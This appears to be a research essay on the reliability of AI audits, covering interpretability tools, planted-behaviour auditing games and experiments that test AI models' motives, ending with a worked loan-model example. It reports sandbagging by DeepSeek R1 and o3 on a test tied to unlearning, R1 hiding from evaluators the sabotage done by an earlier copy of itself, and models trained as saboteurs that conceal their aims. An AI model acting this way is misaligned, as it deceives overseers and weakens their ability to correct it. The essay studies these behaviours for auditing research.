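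To measure how often such guesses are right, the researchers turned the experiments into claims that an edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it had changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims are plausible too, because the agent had thought those edits worth trying.

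Claude Opus 4.8 judged these claims after reading only the original conversation. It was right about 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A strong model's sense of what causes behaviour is therefore worth something, but it was wrong about one claim in four. (This isn't the share of sensible explanations that are wrong, since Opus was judging single edits and didn't have to name a cause.)

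Opus did much worse when it had to explain a behaviour in its own words. Two Qwen models judged whether people on a Reddit forum had behaved badly, after the user offered an opinion. For each model, the researchers picked 300 cases in which it agreed with the user. The opinion had changed the verdict in half of these cases and had made little or no difference in the other half. The researchers asked Opus to explain the model's answers, and it attributed them to the user's opinion in every case.

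Deferring to users is a well-known fault of language models, so an informed auditor would expect this explanation. When the researchers also asked Opus directly whether removing the opinion would change the answer, it wrongly blamed the opinion in only 12% of the relevant cases for one model and 3% for the other, but it missed 33% and 68% of the cases in which the opinion had mattered. Some of the difference may be due to the wording, because an opinion can be one reason for an answer without being decisive, but auditors usually face the open question.

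### What the interpretability tools added

The researchers then gave the predicting models one of three tools for reading activations: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows the chance that a predictor rated a random true claim about Gemma as more probable than a random false one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

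| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. Changing the number of tool calls made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the prompts. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For the natural language autoencoder, a judge found the causal link stated explicitly for only 0.6% of the true claims.

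Sometimes an interpretability tool made the wrong explanation more convincing. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity. Without the autoencoder, the same predictor had noticed the default and got the explanation right.

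A model's own reasoning can mislead in the same way. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, reasoning in its chain of thought that the show was a big hit. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it in four of 30 answers. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who favoured the rightmost stockings, also gave sensible reasons for a choice that depended on position.

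In a post accompanying *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers note that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes, whereas developers use these tools on subtler ones, such as a model writing code to fool its grader. Those more sophisticated behaviours may leave clearer traces in the activations. But the researchers add that published case studies rarely compare the tools with someone who only reads the transcript, so readers can't tell how much the tools added. They conclude that claims about causes based on these tools are only suggestive.

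### Whether the right cause is among the first few guesses

The strongest evidence for relying on priors comes from the same researchers. They took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with natural language autoencoders and described them, without the causes, to two older Claude models. Each model listed its five best hypotheses for each behaviour, and repeated this ten times. The table shows how often the published cause ranked first and how often it ranked in the top three.

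| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1: first / top three | Opus 4.5: first / top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Badly translated training data | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong output and gives the right answer | Had already worked out the answer | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | Plans the rhyme in advance | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
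| Keeps repeating an answer that its own reasoning contradicts | Memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

The published cause was among the first three guesses in 74 of 80 attempts, and it was the first guess in 57. In every row, it was among the first three at least 60% of the time. The researchers expect a frontier model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to find roughly the right cause of an unexpected behaviour. If so, the bad lot objection matters much less for a strong AI auditor than for a person, because the true rule will usually be on the AI's list.

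Four behaviours is a small sample, however, and not a random one. Case studies get published when someone finds a satisfying cause, so a behaviour with a senseless cause would probably not be in the table. The researchers also knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, and may have unintentionally included clues. The investigation was published after both Claude models were trained, but Anthropic had publicised the planning of rhymes in 2025, and that may have been in Opus 4.5's training data.

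An auditor who reports only the first item on a list of 100 also gets no benefit from the right cause appearing lower down. Even in these favourable cases, the model's top-ranked hypothesis was not the published cause in 23 of the 80 attempts.

### Audits of planted behaviours

Alignment audits look for hidden or unintended behaviours, and researchers often test auditing methods on models in which such behaviours have been planted deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which three of four human teams found a model's secret objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it.

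Also in 2025, Anthropic gave the same challenge to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. One weakness was that agents fixated on their early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time, so pooling could have raised the rate this much even if every agent stuck to its first idea. Anthropic had also used this challenge to develop the agents, which may have inflated their success rates.

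The 56 models in AuditBench combine 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. When Sheshadri and colleagues' agent could only chat with the target model, its ten guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool had a second model write many varied openings, had the target continue them as plain text, and returned the results to the agent. Averaged over all tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest.

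A person working with an agent did better in a simpler auditing game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tool ran about 2,100 test conversations on each model, and Bowman had two hours to read the results. He classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% sure about each saboteur.

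The tool's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The tool had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence got lost among thousands of other conversations. Plausibility didn't cause these misses. The task was also easier than most audits, because Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage and the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide it.

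### Sensible wrong answers and false alarms

Wrong answers are better evidence of a plausibility prior than low success rates, and some wrong answers in AuditBench are consistent with such a prior. One model has a planted tendency to become drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. Some agents could read summaries of test conversations that directly described the rising enthusiasm, but they mistook it for sycophancy.

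Those summaries came from Petri, a tool that puts models through test scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat. Half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with only chat almost never raised. Agents with the summaries identified the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with only chat, but they identified the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60.

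Another tool changed the models' activations to make them more honest. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating these false reports. The success rate with this tool was 22.3%, compared with 35.5% for chat alone.

Models can also make false confessions that sound sensible without any such interference. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) pressed an ordinary Llama model with no planted behaviour to reveal its hidden goal. It invented something close to the AuditBench behaviour of making users emotionally attached in 9% of its answers, and something close to promoting itself in 6.5%. After the researchers trained it on the answers of another ordinary model, both figures peaked at 16.5%. For the other 12 of the 14 behaviours, the peak was at most 1.5%. Many people already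 suspect chatbots of having the first two goals.

Treutlein and colleagues' human auditor handled false alarms better. He saw red flags in both harmless models, one of which gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor. He looked for further examples of clear sabotage but couldn't substantiate any, and he put the chance that either model was a saboteur below 50%, though in a real audit someone would have followed up on those flags.

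### Odd behaviours and odd reasons

Most of the behaviours in AuditBench are ones AI safety researchers already worry about, such as flattery, secret political loyalties and cheating on coding tests. An AI auditor that has learned from those researchers' writing will suspect the same things. With ten guesses, it could probably identify some models' behaviours without talking to the models. Finding these behaviours is therefore poor evidence that an auditor would find one nobody had thought of.

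A few of the behaviours are stranger. One model defends the dignity of inanimate objects, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. Agents that could only chat with the models rarely discovered this favouritism but reliably discovered flattery. Prasanna and colleagues found that the flattering model showed its behaviour in over 80% of its answers to ordinary prompts, while the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers did so in about 0.01%. Agents would struggle to find any behaviour that rare, whether or not it was odd.

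Oddness can make a behaviour easier to notice. In an example from Anthropic, one of its agents suspected that a model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. Bowman found much of his evidence against the saboteurs in conversations that the automated tool had scored as bizarre.

The loan model approves some applicants and refuses others, as any lender would, and only its reason is odd. Planted behaviours mostly combine an unusual output with a fairly natural trigger. They could test premise 3 only if researchers planted arbitrary reasons behind ordinary behaviour, as in *Pando*. Even then, they would measure how well auditors find such reasons, not how often ordinary models have them.

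### Suspected motives that researchers tested

Auditors worry most about a model's reasons when it does something alarming. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues set up situations in which models misbehaved or took drastic action without being prompted to, then edited the situations to test possible motives.

In one experiment, a model takes an arithmetic test and reads that if it scores above 50%, the developers will make it unlearn what it knows instead of deploying it. DeepSeek R1 often failed on purpose. Self-preservation is the obvious explanation, and R1's reasoning contains the sentence "The goal is to be deployed." But the reasoning also shows R1 struggling to work out whether the user wanted it to fail. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to make clear that the user was not asking for this, the failures nearly stopped.

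In another case, Kimi K2.5 was improving a funding email when it discovered that the company's main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority. Kimi K2.5 often added a warning to the investors. In a third case, R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself, which had sabotaged a test to keep AI out of autonomous weapons. R1 often hid this from the evaluators.

| Behaviour | Suspected motive | Edit | Rate of behaviour | Result |
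|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 fails a test | Self-preservation | Clarified what the user wanted | 60.5% → 4.2% | Not supported |
| OpenAI's o3 fails the same test | Self-preservation | Clarified what the user wanted | 31.6% → 0% | Not supported |
| Kimi warns investors | Ethical concern | Changed surveillance of people to surveillance of vehicles | 65% → 35% | Largest single factor |
| Kimi warns investors | Protecting investors | Said that investors faced no risk | 65% → 54% | Smaller factor |
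| Kimi warns investors | Legal duty | Said that the work was lawful | 65% → 56% | Smaller factor |
| Kimi warns investors | Protecting the company | Said that disclosure would probably ruin it | 65% → 57% | Not supported |
| R1 hides tampering | Objection to weapons | Attributed the tampering to an employee with the same objection | 46.9% → 7.4% | Not enough by itself |

The evidence against self-preservation is good but not conclusive. One of the edits moved the threat of unlearning into a list of changes marked as removed, although the text said the threat still applied. A model that concluded the threat was gone would have stopped deliberately failing, whatever its motive. Singh and colleagues are also less confident about o3, because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

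Kimi's ethical concern was real but explained only part of its behavior. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to its landlords. A model that simply objected to the surveillance would presumably have told the reporter more often. Kimi seems to have cared particularly about people who were about to make a financial decision without knowing the facts.

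R1 hid the tampering for a surprising reason. It was far more willing to cover for an earlier copy of itself than for an employee with the same objection, and its reasoning included remarks such as "we must be consistent with the previous instance's actions". Deleting such remarks as R1 wrote them lowered its rate of hiding the tampering to 33.0%, so they were part of the cause. Replacing the earlier copy with an employee lowered other models' rates by half at most. Few auditors would have started with this hypothesis, but they could have found it by reading the transcripts.

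The researchers deliberately chose behaviour with several plausible motives, so the first explanation to come to mind will fail more often here than in a random sample. When it did fail, the better explanation was usually sensible too. For example, anyone who has written unclear instructions would think of R1's confusion before self-preservation. An auditor can therefore report the wrong plausible explanation even when the true one isn't arbitrary.

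### How common arbitrary rules are

To find out how often models follow arbitrary rules, researchers would have to sample a model's behaviour at random, have people rate the possible causes for plausibility, and then identify the true causes by experiment. None of these studies did that. CHIVE comes closest, but the way it selects behaviours pushes the estimate up in some ways and down in others.

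CHIVE looks only for unexpected behaviour. Ordinary behaviour probably has a sensible cause more often, so leaving it out would make arbitrary causes look too common. If a user asks for a summary and gets one, for example, the request is very likely the reason. But a model can also give ordinary answers for an arbitrary reason. CHIVE would probably ignore the loan model, because its decisions look sensible 90% of the time.

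The researchers also removed claims whose mechanism was too vague, such as three particular elements of a story together leading the model to choose a certain name. This filter removed between a third and two thirds of the claims, depending on the model. More capable models had fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. The vague mechanisms may well include most of the arbitrary ones, though some will be vague only because the investigator agent never found the real cause.

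So the 73% and 74% come from the part of the data where sensible guesses should work best. But restoring all the removed claims lowered the predictors' scores for Gemma by only a few points, which suggests that common sense is of some use for the rest too. After training on the results of earlier experiments, Qwen3-8B did slightly better than Opus on the vaguest claims about its own behaviour (0.848 against 0.822). Some causes that look arbitrary may therefore follow patterns that an auditor could learn.

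Premise 3 is plausible but unproven for ordinary behaviour, and nobody yet knows whether natural rules account for 30% of it or 95%. For surprising behaviour, the evidence supports only a weaker claim, that a well-informed auditor could usually think of the true cause but would fairly often judge a different one more likely.

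## Ways to keep plausibility from deciding an audit

Auditors can't discard plausibility priors, because they need some way to choose among the rules that fit the evidence. But they can limit how much these priors influence which rules they consider, which tests they run, how they read the results and which explanation they accept. Researchers have tried only some ways of doing this on audits of AI models, and most of the evidence comes from games and simulated science.

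### Getting the true rule onto the list

One remedy is to list several rival rules before testing any of them. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist Chamberlin warned that people come to love an explanation they have proposed, as a parent loves a child, and then dwell on the facts that suit it. He advised investigators to develop several hypotheses so that they don't become attached to only one.

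In *Strong Inference*, Platt (1964) turned this into a routine. Scientists list alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment in which every possible outcome would rule out at least one of them, run it, and repeat with the hypotheses that remain. Platt credited this routine with the rapid progress of molecular biology and high-energy physics, though critics have objected that he idealised those fields.

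The method suits the loan auditor less well than a biologist. Chamberlin asked for "every rational explanation", and a list of rational lending rules would probably include income, debts and employment but not time at an address by itself. Chamberlin also liked the method because it prepares people to find several causes at once. He thought rivers, glaciers and a bending crust had all helped to form the basins of the Great Lakes. An auditor who expects several causes could easily settle on the wrong rule, such as "a good income and three years at the address".

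In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how much a list of rival rules helps AI investigators. They had to find altered laws of physics from *NewtonBench* and the laws that govern the speed of enzyme reactions. Some worked unaided, some drew up four candidate rules at a time and picked the most promising, and some ran experiments meant to refute their rule before submitting it. The researchers' own system, EpiCompass, also draws up four candidates, but keeps a record of every rule it has considered, how well each fits the evidence, and what remains unexplained. The table shows how often each approach found the right law.

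| Model and task | No aid | Four candidates | Refutation tests | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, physics | 46.6% | 49.9% | 53.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, physics | 37.7% | 40.3% | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B, physics | 66.5% | 67.0% | 66.5% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, enzymes | 64.2% | 61.7% | 75.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, enzymes | 87.7% | 80.2% | 70.4% | 90.1% |
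| Muse-Glimmer-30B, enzymes | 69.1% | 70.4% | 67.9% | 85.2% |

Drawing up four candidates made little difference on its own, and sometimes made results worse. The model picked a favourite straight away, which isn't quite what Chamberlin recommended. EpiCompass, which keeps the rival candidates, did better in every row. Using more than four candidates didn't help much. With the weakest Gemini model, accuracy on the enzyme task rose from 74.1% with one or two candidates to 79.0% with four, then hardly changed with up to 16, presumably because a model's later ideas resemble its earlier ones.

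To find a rule that nobody would think of, an auditor can add candidates from a search program that ignores what the variables mean. *Pando* tested this directly on audited models, and its tree search, which used no knowledge about cars, slightly outperformed GPT-5.1.

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, illustrates the benefit and the cost. His system starts with textbook laws and a language model's suggestions, and requests more whenever the best law predicts badly. He compared it with LLM-AutoSciLab, which searches more freely among formulas. In one case, the speed of an enzyme reaction depended on two quantities through a simple power law. After 15 experiments, Murphy's system reported a law in which the speed levels off at high concentrations, as it usually does in enzyme reactions, and its error was more than twice the limit for passing. LLM-AutoSciLab predicted well, but its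 formula included all seven available quantities, five of them irrelevant. In another case, where the law was more complicated but conventional, Murphy's system passed and LLM-AutoSciLab failed badly with a formula that raised temperature to the power of about 26.

Wide searches also find rules that fit by chance. A form with 20 fields has 190 pairs of fields. If the best rule for each irrelevant pair had a 1% chance of fitting the file, about two false rules would fit on average. That is tolerable only if the auditor can test the rules on cases outside the file.

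If a language model takes free text, someone has to choose the "fields" before a program can search them. That person may leave out the feature that matters, so the search removes less of the prior's influence than it would if the fields were already defined.

### Choosing the most informative test

Once there are several candidates, the auditor can calculate which test should distinguish them best. The usual measure is expected information gain. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

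H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each candidate rule, and the sum runs over all of them. Two equally likely rules have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of a test x is the amount by which the auditor expects x to reduce that uncertainty:

EIG(x) = H(before the test) − average H(after the test)

The average covers the possible results, weighted by how probable the auditor thinks each one is.

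The loan auditor who gives the income rule a 95% probability and the residence rule 5% has an entropy of 0.286 bits. If the auditor submits an applicant who earns 55,000 and moved last year, the model's decision will settle which of the two rules is right, so the auditor gains all 0.286 bits. An applicant on whom the rules agree provides no information. A random application has a 10% chance of separating the rules, so its expected gain is only 0.029 bits. If the auditor had to rely on the bank's records, with one decision in ten mistyped, even the well-chosen applicant would provide only 0.115 bits on average.

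The calculation has a weakness because it uses the auditor's prior. Suppose the auditor also thinks the income threshold is equally likely to be 40,000 or 45,000. Testing an applicant who earns 42,000 and has spent ten years at one address would yield 0.998 bits, over three times as much as testing the applicant who earns 55,000 and moved last year. An auditor following the formula would therefore refine the income threshold before checking whether income matters at all.

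The auditor can fix this by giving the income and residence rules equal weight when choosing tests, then using their actual prior when reporting a conclusion. With equal weights, the test that separates the rules has an expected information gain of 1 bit, compared with 0.811 bits for the threshold test. If income was the right rule, this approach wastes a query or two.

Several recent systems combine a language model with this kind of calculation. One of them, *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), plays 20 Questions. It prompts a language model to list possible answers, discards those that contradict earlier replies, and prompts the model to propose questions. It then calculates the gain from each question and asks the one with the largest gain. Across 18 combinations of model and topic, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over just telling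 the model to ask good questions.

The arithmetic was important. GPT-4o correctly identified an animal 45% of the time unaided and 93% of the time with the program. When it chose among the program's candidate questions by its own judgment, it succeeded 70% of the time. Discarding contradicted answers was at least as important, since success fell to 25% when the program relied on the model to judge which answers were still possible. These are older models, and newer ones may need less help.

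*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a similar advantage in choosing biology experiments. Methods that calculated the information gain got about 2.5 times as much information as the best frontier model choosing unaided, though the two approaches tied on one dataset. One of these methods needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random selection to reach a given level of belief, but did only slightly better than Claude Opus 5 choosing unaided.

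*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the kind of equal starting weights the loan auditor needs. Claude Opus 5.5 proposes forms of equation, and a numerical program fits and compares them, then picks the next experiment. On three of four sets of simulated science problems, the system recovered some laws exactly, while LLM-AutoSciLab recovered none. The researchers also compared ways of choosing experiments on two of the four sets. Choosing experiments both to separate the forms and to estimate their constants gave a lower final error than pursuing either goal alone or choosing at random, though on one set the differences had nearly disappeared by the end.

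Improvement doesn't always come from careful selection. In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) gave two older OpenAI models a staged procedure for finding the altered laws in *NewtonBench*. A program first varies one input at a time and fits a simple formula to the results. The model then proposes laws, the program chooses further measurements, and a fresh prompt produces the final answer. The table compares this procedure with letting the model experiment freely, on medium-difficulty laws, when both could run code.

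| Model | Measurements, free → staged | Prediction error, free → staged | Right law, free → staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.5 → 8.6 | 2.514 → 0.202 | 16.7% → 40.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.0 → 8.9 | 0.626 → 0.149 | 37.5% → 43.1% |

The staged results combine three ways of choosing the later measurements. Two were based on where the proposed laws disagreed most, and the third was random. With GPT-4.1, random choice led to the right law in 11 of 24 attempts, and each of the other two methods did so in 10. With GPT-4.1-mini, the counts were 9 for random choice and 10 for each of the others. Varying one input at a time may explain much of the staged procedure's benefit. The procedure also limited each batch to four measurements, while the free models had no enforced limit, so Mandve and Fernando don't attribute its use of fewer measurements to better choices.

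None of these systems audited an AI model. The same calculations should be easy to apply to a model that takes a short form as input. For a language model, the auditor has to estimate how likely each answer is under each candidate rule, and an investigator agent's estimates may reflect the same expectations the auditor is trying to control.

### Reading results without the expected answer

Even a perfect test won't help an auditor who explains away the result, so one precaution is to hide the variable names from the person or program that fits the rule. In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue for a strict separation in which AI agents may explain data and suggest methods, but not supply causal links or prior probabilities to the algorithm that looks for causes. They point out that once a language model's beliefs enter the search, it is hard to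 tell whether a link in the result came from the data or from something the model had read. Their case study of a personality questionnaire illustrates the approach but doesn't measure how many errors it prevents.

Hiding names deprives the auditor of useful evidence, because guesses based on names are often right. In the invented four-cell experiment described earlier, hiding names lowered the auditor's success rate on the natural rule from 90% to 70% and raised it on the arbitrary rule from 50% to 70%. On those figures, hiding names improves the overall success rate only if fewer than half of all models follow natural rules.

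It is better to use two analysts, one who sees the names and one who doesn't. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would find the natural rule 97% of the time and the arbitrary rule 85% of the time. When they disagree, the auditor knows which two rules to test against each other. This doubles the work, and the analyst who doesn't see the names can still sometimes infer them from the values or the explanations.

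Yuh and colleagues hid the names from every system in their main comparison, so it can't show whether hiding them helped or hurt. They did test a related precaution, using a calculation to choose the rule that fits best. Opus 5.5 saw 20 measurements and 12 candidate equations, one of which had the true form. It chose correctly 79.3% of the time. Choosing the equation under which the data were most probable, averaged over the possible values of its constants, was correct 84.8% of the time. The calculation did much better than the model on a set of ecological and statistical problems (63.0% against 18.5%) but worse on altered laws of physics (78.6% against 90.0%). A numerical score is therefore a useful second opinion, but an auditor shouldn't always let it overrule the model.

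Auditors can also write down what each rule predicts before they see the result. *EvoSCM* (2026), an AI system for finding causes, requires its agent to commit to predictions before an experiment so that it can't rationalise the outcome afterwards. This takes almost no effort, and it might have stopped the AI researcher that described a failed test of its circuit as strong support. Auditors still need a way to deal with errors in the data, such as agreeing beforehand to submit any surprising application a second time.

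Telling auditors to "consider the opposite" takes even less effort. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Asking people to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite helped, while asking them to be fair and unbiased did little. The loan auditor who dismisses a high earner's refusal as a typing error could ask whether they would also have suspected a typing error if the record had shown an approval. A similar instruction, Think-in-Opposites, helped some language models find number rules, but nobody appears to have tried either instruction in an audit of a model's hidden rule.

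Keeping explicit track of the evidence also seems to help AI investigators drop a bad rule, but it apparently helps them less to think of an unusual one. Yu and colleagues analysed 243 attempts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and found that, with EpiCompass, the model recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief in 9.5% of attempts, down from 15.7%. The share in which it explored too narrowly fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%.

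### What an explanation has to beat

Before accepting an explanation, an auditor can compare it with a guess based only on knowledge of the domain. Someone who has never seen the model's decisions writes down the rule they would expect, and the explanation has to do better than that guess. Leavitt and Morcos describe a similar comparison for heat maps. Researchers compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that doesn't use the model, and many looked very similar.

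An explanation's score depends on the choice of test cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the domain guess, the income rule, is wrong about 50 high earners and 50 low earners. The table shows how four explanations would score.

| Explanation | All 1,000 | The 100 where the domain guess is wrong | The other 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good income | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Good income and three years at the address | 95% | 50% | 100% |
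| Three years at the address | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The reverse of the income rule | 10% | 100% | 0% |

The combined rule looks excellent on its overall score. It would also score perfectly on the 50 applicants where it disagrees with the domain guess, all of them high earners who moved recently. It fails on low earners with a long-standing address, because it and the domain guess both wrongly predict that the model will refuse them. The auditor should therefore test an explanation on every case where the domain guess is wrong about the model, and also on the cases where the guess is right, to catch an explanation that simply predicts the opposite of the guess.

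This requirement can't apply as it stands to a model that does use income, because the domain guess is then never wrong and the correct explanation can't beat it. In that case, the auditor should report that the model behaves as expected and say how hard they looked for exceptions. Requiring auditors to find something surprising would produce false alarms.

Studies of model explanations have already used such baselines. CHIVE, for example, included predictors that saw only the conversation. Audits of planted behaviours seldom include the equivalent, an agent that has to guess the behaviour without talking to the model.

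Auditors also need testing, both on models with planted arbitrary rules and on models with nothing planted. Suppose an auditor finds 80% of planted arbitrary rules but also reports such a rule in 10% of models without one. If 30% of real models follow arbitrary rules, 77% of the auditor's reports of such rules will be right, but if only 5% do, the share falls to 30%. Since nobody knows how common arbitrary rules are, a high detection rate alone is little help in judging how far to trust a report.

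Both kinds of test exist, but few studies combine them. *Pando* uses random rules, and Treutlein and colleagues included two harmless models alongside their sabotaging models. Training enough models of each kind is expensive, and an auditor may learn to recognise signs that a rule was planted.

### The loan audit, step by step

Suppose the bank gives the auditor 20 past decisions with no typing errors and lets the auditor submit made-up applications on a form with 20 fields. All 20 decisions happen to fit the income rule.

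Before opening the file, the auditor writes down the domain guess, an income of at least 40,000, and gives it a probability of 95%. A colleague suggests rival rules based on debts and time in the current job. A program that sees the fields only as "field 1" to "field 20" looks for any single-field rule that fits. Suppose the debt rule doesn't fit the file, but four others do: income, time in the current job, time as a customer of the bank and time at the address.

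To choose tests, the auditor gives the four rules equal weight, so the entropy is 2 bits. The best test splits the rules evenly, with two predicting approval and two predicting refusal, because it yields 1 bit of information. Applicant A earns 55,000, has been in the same job for four years and moved 12 months ago. Applicant B earns 28,000, has just started a job and has spent 12 years in the same flat. Both are new customers. The auditor records every prediction before submitting either application, and adds two combined rules.

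| Rule | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Approve | Refuse |
| Time in the job | Approve | Refuse |
| Time as a customer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Time at the address | Refuse | Approve |
| Both income and address | Refuse | Refuse |
| Either income or address | Approve | Approve |
| **The model's decision** | **Refuse** | **Approve** |

Only the address rule predicted both decisions. The auditor submits the two applications again and gets the same answers, so a clerk's mistake is no longer a likely explanation.

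The true rule might still be missing from the list, so the auditor takes one approved and one refused applicant and changes each of the other 19 fields in turn. None of these 38 changes affects the decision. Changing the time at the address does, and the threshold must lie between 12 and 144 months. By repeatedly halving that range, the auditor needs at most eight more applications to find that the threshold is 36 months.

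The auditor then submits 299 applications drawn at random from the kind the bank receives. The domain guess is wrong on about 30 of them, and the address rule is right on all 299. If the address rule failed on 1% or more of applications, the auditor would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

Finally, the auditor repeats the procedure on two test models without knowing which is which. One lends based on income, and the other follows an arbitrary rule. An auditor who reports something odd about the income model should be less confident in their findings about the bank's model.

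Not counting these control models, the audit takes at most 349 applications, including the two repeats. Two applications were enough to tell whether the model used income or time at the address, and nearly all the others check for rules that nobody had listed. The auditor can tell the bank that its model bases loan decisions on time at the address and ignores income, but that a different rule could still apply to fewer than 1% of applicants.
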